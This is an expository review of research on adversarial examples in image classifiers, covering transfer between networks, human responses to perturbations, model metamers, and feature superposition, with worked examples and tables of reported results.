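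Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. For adversarial examples to transfer well, two networks must therefore learn from the data in similar ways, not just share it. But part of the gap comes from how the attack works. Adversarial examples made on a contrastive network with the usual contrastive loss only reduced a supervised network's accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the contrastive network's activations away from their original values, reduced it to 33.2%.

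Li and colleagues also doubt that the robust dataset makes networks robust. Using AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, they measured a robust accuracy of 18.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues' figure of 21.9% was therefore not badly inflated. Robust accuracy was 12.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which is a harder test because changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.87, more than the 0.5 allowed in the first test.

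Training on the robust dataset still gives much less robustness than adversarial training. In Crawford and colleagues' version, the network trained on the robust dataset scored 2.0% at 8/255, while the adversarially trained one scored 61.6%. Li and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues think instead that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, because only 9.6% of the successful attacks on it at that budget were bugs by their measure. When they used this network as the filter for another dataset, the pictures also resembled those from an ordinary network. If they are right, nobody has yet built a training set that contains only robust features. A network can find new non-robust features in pictures that a robust network has filtered, so the features it learns depend on the training as well as the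 images.

### Medical images and ordinary mistakes

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images, with every image reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Networks trained only on relabelled adversarial examples reached 59.2% accuracy on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images (chance is 11%), and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST (chance is 50%). They chose the target labels at random and did not run a next-class version, so some of this accuracy may come from the leakage that Goh described.

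Mouton and colleagues also tested whether the patterns remain useful after ordinary image changes such as blur, noise or different contrast. On unaltered PathMNIST images, an ordinary network scored 88.6% and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. On the degraded images, the ordinary network fell to 24.9% and the adversarially trained one to 45.8%. Four of the five datasets showed this reversal. Non-robust features can thus predict well in the data a network was trained on and poorly elsewhere. This complicates the description of them as true facts about the world, because some may be facts about how a particular set of images was made.

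Even within one dataset, a feature that is useful on average can point to the wrong class in a particular image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 2,140 images that an ordinary one got wrong, while the reverse was true of 5,002. When the researchers removed the finest detail from those 2,140 images, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. They infer that the fine detail had misled it.

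Some recovery was bound to happen, because the ordinary network had misclassified all 2,140 pictures and almost any change will correct a few borderline cases. Cropping 2% from the edges likewise removed about a third of the pictures from the group but added about as many others.

Zhang and colleagues then moved the fine detail from these pictures onto others that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the new picture the old wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The original errors therefore came from a combination of fine detail and the larger shapes around it, rather than from a texture that would mislead the network on any picture. Non-robust features like these would be hard to isolate and show to a person, even for someone who knew which pictures contained them.

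## Experiments on whether people respond to the same perturbations

The training-data experiments found patterns that help a network recognise deer but that people do not notice. People can still be influenced by things they do not notice, so psychologists have tested whether the same perturbations affect human choices. PGD cannot be run on a person, so they make the perturbations with networks and measure how well they transfer to people. The scores mean little unless they are compared with chance, because someone who presses one of two buttons at random is right half the time.

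### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made the task hard enough for small effects to show. Their 38 participants saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns, and then chose between two labels. The labels were cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

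The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, which helps it transfer, and blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 levels out of 255 (the ℓ∞ budget), four times the common limit of 8, so the perturbations were visible. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation had the same strength and texture but was no longer aligned with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

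People made more errors when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. In a later analysis of the same data, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect was weakest for spiders and snakes.

More errors could mean that the perturbation hid something useful, such as a dog's muzzle. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials in which both labels were wrong. For example, they perturbed an image of an airplane towards "dog", with a budget of 40, and asked people whether it showed a cat or a dog. Hiding parts of an airplane gives people no reason to prefer "dog", yet they chose the target label more than half the time in all three groups of pictures. The effect was clear in quick answers but not statistically detectable in the slowest third. With unlimited time, people generally still gave the original label.

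### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people. They mostly tested whether people could guess a machine's answers to pictures, rather than whether people respond to the same perturbations, and they told participants that the machine's answers were surprising. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. These have no true class, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Other experiments used digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with an altered surface texture.

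Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of participants who scored above chance, which was 88% when people chose from 48 labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that matching the network's label on two of 48 pictures was enough to score above chance, and calculated that 45% of blindfolded people would have done so. They recalculated the results as average agreement with the network.

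| Pictures | Number of options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images that look like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
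| Altered digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered texture | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People's agreement with the network also depended on the other labels offered. Dujmović and colleagues tested ten fooling images, including one that a network classified as a volcano, which contains a fluorescent orange curve. When people chose between the network's label and three random ones, agreement averaged 49.8%. A second group of 100 people chose between labels that fitted the visible features equally well, with alternatives to "volcano" such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Their agreement fell to 28.5%, against a chance level of 25%. The network's confidence was above 99% with a thousand labels to choose from. People apparently used colour and rough shape to rule out bad options, rather than recognising the object the network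 had named.

These experiments provide little evidence about faint perturbations. The one with altered digits came closest to testing them, and people did only slightly better than chance. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture, and noted that such perturbations are often too small to change any pixel on a monitor. They also argued that a person can think a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, whereas a classifier has to pick a label either way.

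### Small perturbations and unlimited time

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested much smaller perturbations, which changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. Participants viewed two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, then chose which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not choose between them by identifying it.

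| First version | Second version | Participants | Choices of the predicted version, above 50% | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, made more cat-like for networks | Cat, made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points | One version may just be sharper |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | Same perturbation, mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points | One version may look more distorted |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | Perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | The question is strange |

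The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, averaged over the budgets and four sets of classes, one of which is cats. The third design is the most convincing because the researchers asked about the same pair in two ways. People tended to choose one version when asked which was more like a cat and the other when asked which was more like a truck, so sharpness or distortion alone cannot explain their choices.

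Even a budget of 2 had a reliable but very small effect. In the third design, people chose the predicted version on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%.

A score of 52% does not mean that people misclassified 52% of the pictures, or even 2%. Suppose that a person's impression of how cat-like a picture is varies randomly from one look to the next, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the perturbations make one version more cat-like by d, the person picks it with probability

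Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. This equals 52% when d is about 0.07. Now suppose that the person calls a picture a cat only if the impression passes some threshold, and that an omelette normally falls 4 standard deviations short of it. A shift of 0.07 raises the probability of calling the omelette a cat from about 3 in 100,000 to about 4 in 100,000. The comparison can therefore detect an influence that would almost never change what someone calls the picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single perturbed pictures, they made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16.

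A further experiment hints that people were responding partly to edges. The researchers made one perturbation with convolutional networks and another with self-attention networks, which compare all parts of an image with one another and rely somewhat more on shape. When 396 people were asked which picture looked more like the target, they chose the self-attention version on about 60% to 63% of trials. The self-attention perturbations followed edges more closely, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with this difference (0.16). But when people judged each kind of perturbation separately, the effects were similar, at 52.5% and 51.5%.

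### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a much larger effect in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, using perturbations made with adversarially trained networks. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab, so chance accuracy was about 11%. The ℓ2 budget was 30, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 brightness levels. Random noise of that size hardly affects human recognition.

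With untargeted perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. With targeted ones, people chose the target category 60% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had almost no effect. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, within the same size limit, was also ineffective. The disruption was much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the brief display was not responsible for it.

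The two networks had the same design, so the difference must come from their training. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on non-robust features, and the features it still relies on evidently include some that people use too. The match is incomplete, because a perturbation typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as much as it disrupted a second robust network.

It is debatable whether these pictures fooled anyone. If most people see a bird where there used to be a dog, the picture may now simply show a bird. Elsayed and colleagues had foreseen this problem and wrote that fooling people with unlimited time would require a better source of correct labels than human judgement. *L-WISE* (2024) illustrates the problem. It used similar methods to make pictures easier to recognise by perturbing them towards their correct class, and in one case what looked like another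 antelope appeared in the foreground.

Gaziv and colleagues left open which changes work on everyone and which work only on particular people. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) fitted networks to individual participants' answers to make pictures that would steer each person's choices. The individual fitting improved the networks' predictions by only about 2%.

### Human accuracy at the standard CIFAR-10 budget

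If attacks on robust networks can change what people see, some images in standard robustness tests may no longer match their labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for such images in CIFAR-10, using the usual ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. They attacked their own network, the most robust one at the time, and it still classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Three members of the research team then sorted the other 2,629 attacked images into the ten classes, a task in which random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

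On average the three raters got about 64% right. Assuming that people would also get all of the network's 7,371 images right, the researchers estimated human accuracy as

(7,371 + 0.637 × 2,629) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5%.

The researchers judged 727 images invalid, meaning that the labelled object was no longer recognisable. An image counted as valid if at least two of four raters (three people and the AI model GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong label. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate of human accuracy rises to 96.5%.

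The researchers had also extrapolated from many training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power went into training. Because the two figures agreed, they concluded that the test itself probably limits how high a network can score. To score 100%, a network would have to label hundreds of pictures as things that people can no longer see in them.

The exact figure is less reliable than the general conclusion. There were only three raters, all from one team, and the calculation assumes that people make no mistakes on the 7,371 images the raters didn't see. CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 by 32 pixels, and the raters misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 they saw even without the attack. Those errors account for roughly 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points missing from a perfect score.

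The ceiling also depends on which network is attacked. Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that perturbations made for an ordinary network would mislead people much less. An attack designed for human vision might mislead them more, and Bartoldson and colleagues state that their figure does not measure human performance under such an attack.

### Different pictures that a network cannot tell apart

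Adversarial perturbations change a network's response but mostly not a person's. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) looks for the reverse, changes that are obvious to people but do not affect a network's response. For instance, a unit that only adds the brightness of two pixels has the same activation for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), although a person sees the bright side switch.

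Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activations at a chosen stage for a natural photograph. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. They called the result a model metamer. Because every later stage depends only on the matched one, the network also gives the metamer the photograph's label. They set no perturbation budget, so the metamer did not have to resemble the photograph.

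About 20 people in each experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They recognised the metamers matched at early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. For all ten standard networks in the first two experiments, recognition fell at later stages and ended near chance. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture.

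Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognise, though still harder than natural photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this benefit. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) found a similar advantage when people chose from 12 options to classify pictures that a robust network represents as equivalent.

However, more robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and recognisability (0.31). People also recognised the metamers of one version of AlexNet much better than those of another that was about equally robust. This makes sense, because adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes that people ignore, but does not require it to be sensitive to everything that people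 notice.

Other networks also usually failed to recognise late-stage metamers, and their success closely tracked that of people. Much of what an ordinary network discards therefore seems peculiar to that network. Someone who tried to explain its "dog" activations using only natural photographs of dogs would not learn that certain kinds of noise also produce them.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, obtained a related result by perturbing photographs heavily while keeping the network's label correct. At an ℓ2 distance of 16 on CIFAR-10, or about 74 brightness levels per value, the network was still right every time, but a second network recognised only 48.5% of the pictures. Adversarial training did not prevent this. The direct evidence from people is a five-person pilot, which supported a gap between people and the network but was too small to give a good estimate of its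 size.

### Robust networks that disagree

The most recent human study tested whether robust networks have the same category boundaries as people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. They varied the input of an image generator until one classifier's label was, for example, "lion" and the other's was "race car". This keeps the pictures fairly natural, and there is no perturbation budget because no photograph is perturbed.

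Sixty people judged 1,008 such pictures by choosing between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. Each classifier matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials with pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other participants matched a participant's choice on 85.0% to 86.8% of trials.

The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because whenever two of them give opposite answers, exactly one agrees with the person. More informatively, none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others, and people mostly agreed with each other on pictures that split the networks. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that had no role in making the pictures. They matched individual people on 67.3% of trials, while people matched each other on 81.3%. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because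 the researchers selected pictures that divide robust networks.

### Whether the perturbations are meaningless to people

People can respond to the same perturbations that fool networks. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people's choices shift in the direction the networks predict even when no pixel changes by more than 2 brightness levels, and larger perturbations made with robust networks can visibly turn one animal into another. But perturbations made with ordinary networks affect people so slightly that measuring the effect takes hundreds of participants and a forced choice. The results don't support the idea that people unconsciously see what the network detects.

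Some perturbations may have influenced people because of how researchers made them. Elsayed and colleagues attacked several networks together, as did Veerabadran and colleagues, which favours patterns that the networks share. Gaziv and colleagues found almost no effect with a single ordinary network. These results fit the distinction between perturbations that contain real patterns in the data and those that exploit one network's quirks. None of these experiments tested the distinction directly by showing people Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool one network and do not transfer to others. If the distinction is right, people's choices should stay at 50% in such a test.

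The experiments also don't settle why people respond so weakly. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the limits of the eye may prevent people from picking up the patterns. If so, the difference between people and networks is weak evidence about how people recognise objects. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people who could recognise such patterns would use them to categorise things. Either way, anyone trying to explain a network faces the same practical difficulty, because the participants' choices shifted by a few percentage points without revealing what the patterns were.

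## Experiments on superposition as a cause

The experiments with relabelled images and human participants record only the input images and the resulting labels, not what happens in between. Other researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores information in its activations. In their work, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. They propose that networks pack many features into few dimensions, so that changing one feature also disturbs the values read for others.

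### More features than dimensions

The activations of a layer with m units form a vector h with m entries. A common hypothesis in interpretability research is that this vector is a weighted sum of feature directions,

h = Σ aᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is the direction for feature i and aᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. For a photograph of a dog, the features with large values might be "fur" and "snout". If every direction has length 1, later layers can read feature j by taking the dot product of its direction with h:

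vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), where the sum covers every i other than j.

The first term is the value the network needs. The rest is interference from other features whose directions overlap with vⱼ. Perpendicular directions do not interfere, but m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition.

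*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts overlapping features as being in superposition only if some decoder can recover them accurately enough. For instance, two features can share a single dimension if one raises the activation and the other lowers it, so that h = a₁ − a₂. When only one feature is present, a ReLU applied to h recovers a₁ and another applied to −h recovers a₂. When both are present, they partly cancel and the readings are wrong. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are absent from most inputs.

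Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to store features this way, and made the first link to adversarial attacks. Their toy network receives a list of feature values x, most of them zero, compresses it into fewer numbers and tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The columns of W are the feature directions. When features were present in most inputs, the network stored only as many features as it had dimensions. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in other shapes, such as five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions. Negative values of b let the ReLU units remove small amounts of interference.

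### An example with four classes

A classifier small enough to check by hand shows how an attacker can exploit interference. It receives four numbers, and the true class is the position of the largest. It stores the classes in two dimensions, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). It scores each class by taking the dot product of that class's direction with h.

For the input (0.60, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10), the activations are h = (0.50, 0.40). Class 1 scores 0.50 and class 2 scores 0.40, so the classifier correctly outputs class 1. An attacker then changes each input number by 0.03, to (0.57, 0.53, 0.13, 0.07). The first number is still the largest, but h becomes (0.44, 0.46) and the classifier outputs class 2. With four separate dimensions, the scores would equal the input numbers and the classifier would still output class 1.

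The attack moved the gap between the two scores by 0.12. Half of this came from the first two numbers, which are real evidence about classes 1 and 2. The other half came from the third and fourth numbers, which are irrelevant to which of the first two is larger. A perturbation can therefore contain patterns that a new network could learn from, as the relabelling experiments showed, and still depend on interference to succeed.

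Without an attacker, the classifier makes mistakes only when at least three of the four numbers are above zero. If each is above zero 10% of the time, independently of the others, this happens for about 0.4% of inputs. An attacker can deliberately make a third number positive. Changing (0.60, 0.55, 0, 0) to (0.58, 0.57, 0.02, 0) gives scores of 0.56 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly answers "class 2".

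Superposition does not always have this effect. Suppose that a classifier stores three classes in two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees, so that the dot product of any two directions is −½. The score for class i is then

xᵢ − ½(sum of the other two) = 1.5xᵢ − 0.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃).

The last term is the same for every class, so the largest number always gets the highest score and no adversarial examples exist. An attacker needs interference that favours one class over another.

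### Vulnerability in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues' network without superposition reconstructs the first feature from the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, not the perturbation budget. Small changes to many of the other inputs can therefore add up, as they do in any linear score.

If n feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squares of the features' weights in any one reading add up to n/m. The worst perturbation of a given ℓ2 size therefore moves that reading √(n/m) times as far as it would without superposition. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is about 2.2, and the squared error is 5 times as large. This calculation ignores the ReLU and the bias, which remove some of the interference.

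Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They also pointed out that more training data would not help, because such a network can do best on sparse data by using superposition even if the data are unlimited. But they hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there were already other convincing explanations.

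They also briefly tried adversarial training. It reduced superposition, but eliminating it completely took perturbations as large as 80% of the input's norm.

Gorton and Lewis extended this work in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying the probability that each feature is present from 100% down to 10%. Networks trained on sparser features had more superposition and were more vulnerable. They then repeated the training with a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension and resisted attacks better. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one.

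Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition controls robustness and robustness controls superposition. To test the first half of this claim, they varied superposition by changing the sparsity of the data, but this also changes the inputs under attack. They argue that the change in inputs probably made the effect look smaller than it is, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLU units active for an attacker to exploit. The adversarial training experiment avoids this problem by comparing networks trained on equally sparse data. It shows that training for robustness reduces superposition, but it does not show that the reduction makes the network robust.

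Two results suggest that the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Vulnerability also dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. A likely reason is that raising one feature in a pair pushes the reading of the other below zero, and the ReLU sets negative readings to zero.

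### Calculating the best attack in advance

If interference causes the errors, someone who knows the feature directions should be able to predict the perturbation. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on a larger version of the four-class problem. Their network multiplies the input by a matrix Wₑ to get m activations, then scores each of k classes by the dot product of its direction w with those activations. They proved that the ℓ2 perturbation which most raises the score of class k relative to class j satisfies

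δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ).

A perturbation δ changes the activations by Wₑδ, and therefore changes the gap between the two scores by (wₖ − wⱼ) · Wₑδ. For a fixed length of δ, this change is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ). In the four-class example, w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1), and its dot products with the four class directions are −1, +1, +1 and −1, which match the signs of the changes that fooled the classifier.

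PGD perturbations closely matched the formula's predictions. Their average cosine similarity to the predicted directions was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten and 0.92 with 90 classes in thirty, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. For random directions it was about 0. Adding a ReLU after the last layer made almost no difference. Attacks that do not compute gradients matched less closely, and the similarity fell to 0.55 for one of them with 90 classes.

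The close match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. In a linear network, the gradient that PGD follows is a combination of terms of the form Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), so the two directions should agree whether or not the classes interfere. Without interference, a perturbation in the direction given by the formula raises the evidence for the target class and lowers the evidence for the current one.

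Comparisons between networks are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attacks in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. An attack counted only if it didn't change the true class, which they could compute exactly. They also measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 while varying the number of classes per dimension.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
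|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, no attack succeeded in the other test, but robust accuracy is still below 100%. This may be because ordinary mistakes and inputs whose true class has changed also lower robust accuracy.

In another experiment, the researchers forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to the directions of all the other classes. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

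These experiments show that compression can create adversarial examples. However, the uncompressed network can solve its task perfectly, which no image classifier can do. The compressed four-class network cannot solve it perfectly, because (0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.40, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10) belong to different classes but produce the same activations, (0.30, 0.40). As with the concentric spheres, a classifier that makes no mistakes has no adversarial examples. An image classifier without superposition would still make mistakes, so removing superposition would probably help it less than it helped the toy network.

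### Shared geometry and transfer

Stevinson and colleagues' formula also offers an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. It depends only on the dot products between directions, which don't change when all the directions are rotated or reflected together. Two networks whose directions differ only in this way therefore have the same best attacks.

Suppose that a second four-class network swaps the positions of classes 3 and 4, so that class 3 is stored opposite class 2 and class 4 opposite class 1. On the original input, (0.60, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10), its scores for classes 1 and 2 are 0.50 and 0.40, the same as in the first network. On the altered input, (0.57, 0.53, 0.13, 0.07), the scores don't change, because the changes to the third and fourth numbers exactly cancel the changes to the first two. The attack therefore has no effect. A third network with the first network's arrangement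 turned by 90 degrees would give scores of 0.44 and 0.46 on the altered input and make the same mistake as the first.

Two networks trained separately will arrange their features similarly if the data favour one arrangement over others. Features that are often present together interfere more often, so training tends to arrange them in ways that limit the interference. To test this, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, the inputs for certain pairs of classes tended to be present together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and the inputs for neighbouring classes tended to be present together. They compared 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data.

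| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangements (six classes, two dimensions) | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity score is the correlation between the angles separating classes in one network and the corresponding angles in the other. Transfer rose from 5% to 98% as this score increased.

The transfer of adversarial examples between Szegedy and colleagues' digit networks, trained on separate halves of MNIST, fits the geometric account, because both halves contain the same correlations. It fits the account based on non-robust features in the data equally well, so transfer alone is not evidence for one over the other. The geometric account also predicts that transfer between two networks trained on the same data should depend on how similarly they arrange their features. Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool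 one network and leave others unaffected, might exploit angles between features that are specific to that network, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Image classifiers may not arrange classes the same way every time they are trained. Stevinson and colleagues found that vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together whatever the starting weights. When they started from a network already trained on millions of other photographs, accuracy was nearly perfect and the order of the classes varied from run to run. Their explanation is that the arrangement reflects which classes the network confuses, so when it confuses almost none, training doesn't favor any one order.

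### Which features adversarial training removes

Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced superposition in their toy networks, but they did not establish how. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. To test this, Elimadi used the same toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but labelled 30 features "robust" and 70 "non-robust" in advance. Elimadi then multiplied the values of the robust features by 6.0 and those of the non-robust features by 0.2.

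At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 features labelled non-robust. At the two highest sparsity levels, where features were present 12% or 10% of the time, the ordinary network dropped no features. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by targeting non-robust features.

The match is exact, but the labels do not separate robustness from importance. The network's loss is the squared error of its reconstruction, and a feature 30 times as strong contributes 900 times as much to it. All 70 weak features together account for only about 0.26% of the average squared input, so losing them barely increases the loss. Ordinary training would still keep them if there is room, because storing them reduces the loss slightly. Adversarial training increases the loss from interference, and a network that has to save space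 will drop the features that reduce the loss least, whether or not an attacker can reverse them.

The weak features were also very easy to erase. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's norm, or about 0.9 when each feature is present 10% of the time. At that rate, an input contains about seven weak features, each with a value of at most 0.2. Setting all seven to zero would take an ℓ2 perturbation of about 0.5, well within the budget. Erasing a single strong feature would take at least 5.4, far more than the budget allowed. "Weak" and "strong" therefore describe two extremes, and the result doesn't show what would happen to features in between.

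A modified experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. If the loss counted errors on weak features 900 times as heavily, dropping a weak feature would increase the loss as much as dropping a strong one, but an attacker could still erase weak features just as easily as before. If adversarial training still dropped exactly those 70 features, Elimadi's explanation would be much more convincing.

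An earlier part of the study gives some reason for doubt. When all 100 features had the same strength, so that none was non-robust by design, the adversarially trained network still dropped more features than the ordinary one, and the dropped features tended to interfere more with the others. Elimadi also limited the study to levels of sparsity at which adversarial training consistently removed more features, leaving out sparser and denser data. The experiments support the simpler point that adversarial training can reduce superposition by making a network store fewer features, but they show less clearly why the network drops those particular features.

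### Bottlenecks in vision transformers

Superposition is easy to measure in toy networks because the experimenter knows every feature. In an image classifier, the best place to measure it is the last layer, where each class has a known direction. Classes are commonly in superposition there. For instance, the standard ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 activations.

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the output of vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. They trained versions with bottlenecks of 2, 3, 5 and 10 dimensions on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For each successful attack, they calculated how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class's score, and compared these changes with those predicted from the angles between the class directions. They left out the original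 and target classes, whose scores have to change for the attack to work. For example, in an attack that made a model classify a truck as a car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns, and the average overlap between class directions (the absolute value of their cosine similarity). The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

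| Bottleneck width | Average overlap | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16 as the bottleneck widened, as the theory predicts. The same trend appeared on three other image datasets and in two other network designs. It also appeared without a bottleneck when the researchers increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The stronger penalty made the activations vary in fewer directions. As the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

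Part of the trend follows from geometry alone. The change in each class's score is roughly the dot product of its direction with the change in the bottleneck activations. In two dimensions, a successful attack must move the activations at least partly from the original class towards the target, and the direction of that movement determines how the other scores change. If the class directions were evenly spaced and the movement were otherwise random, the average correlation would be about 0.64. The measured correlation is higher, at 0.89, so the attacks do follow the class directions. A high correlation in a narrow layer shows how a perturbation affects the scores, but it doesn't explain why a small change to the pixels could move the activations so far.

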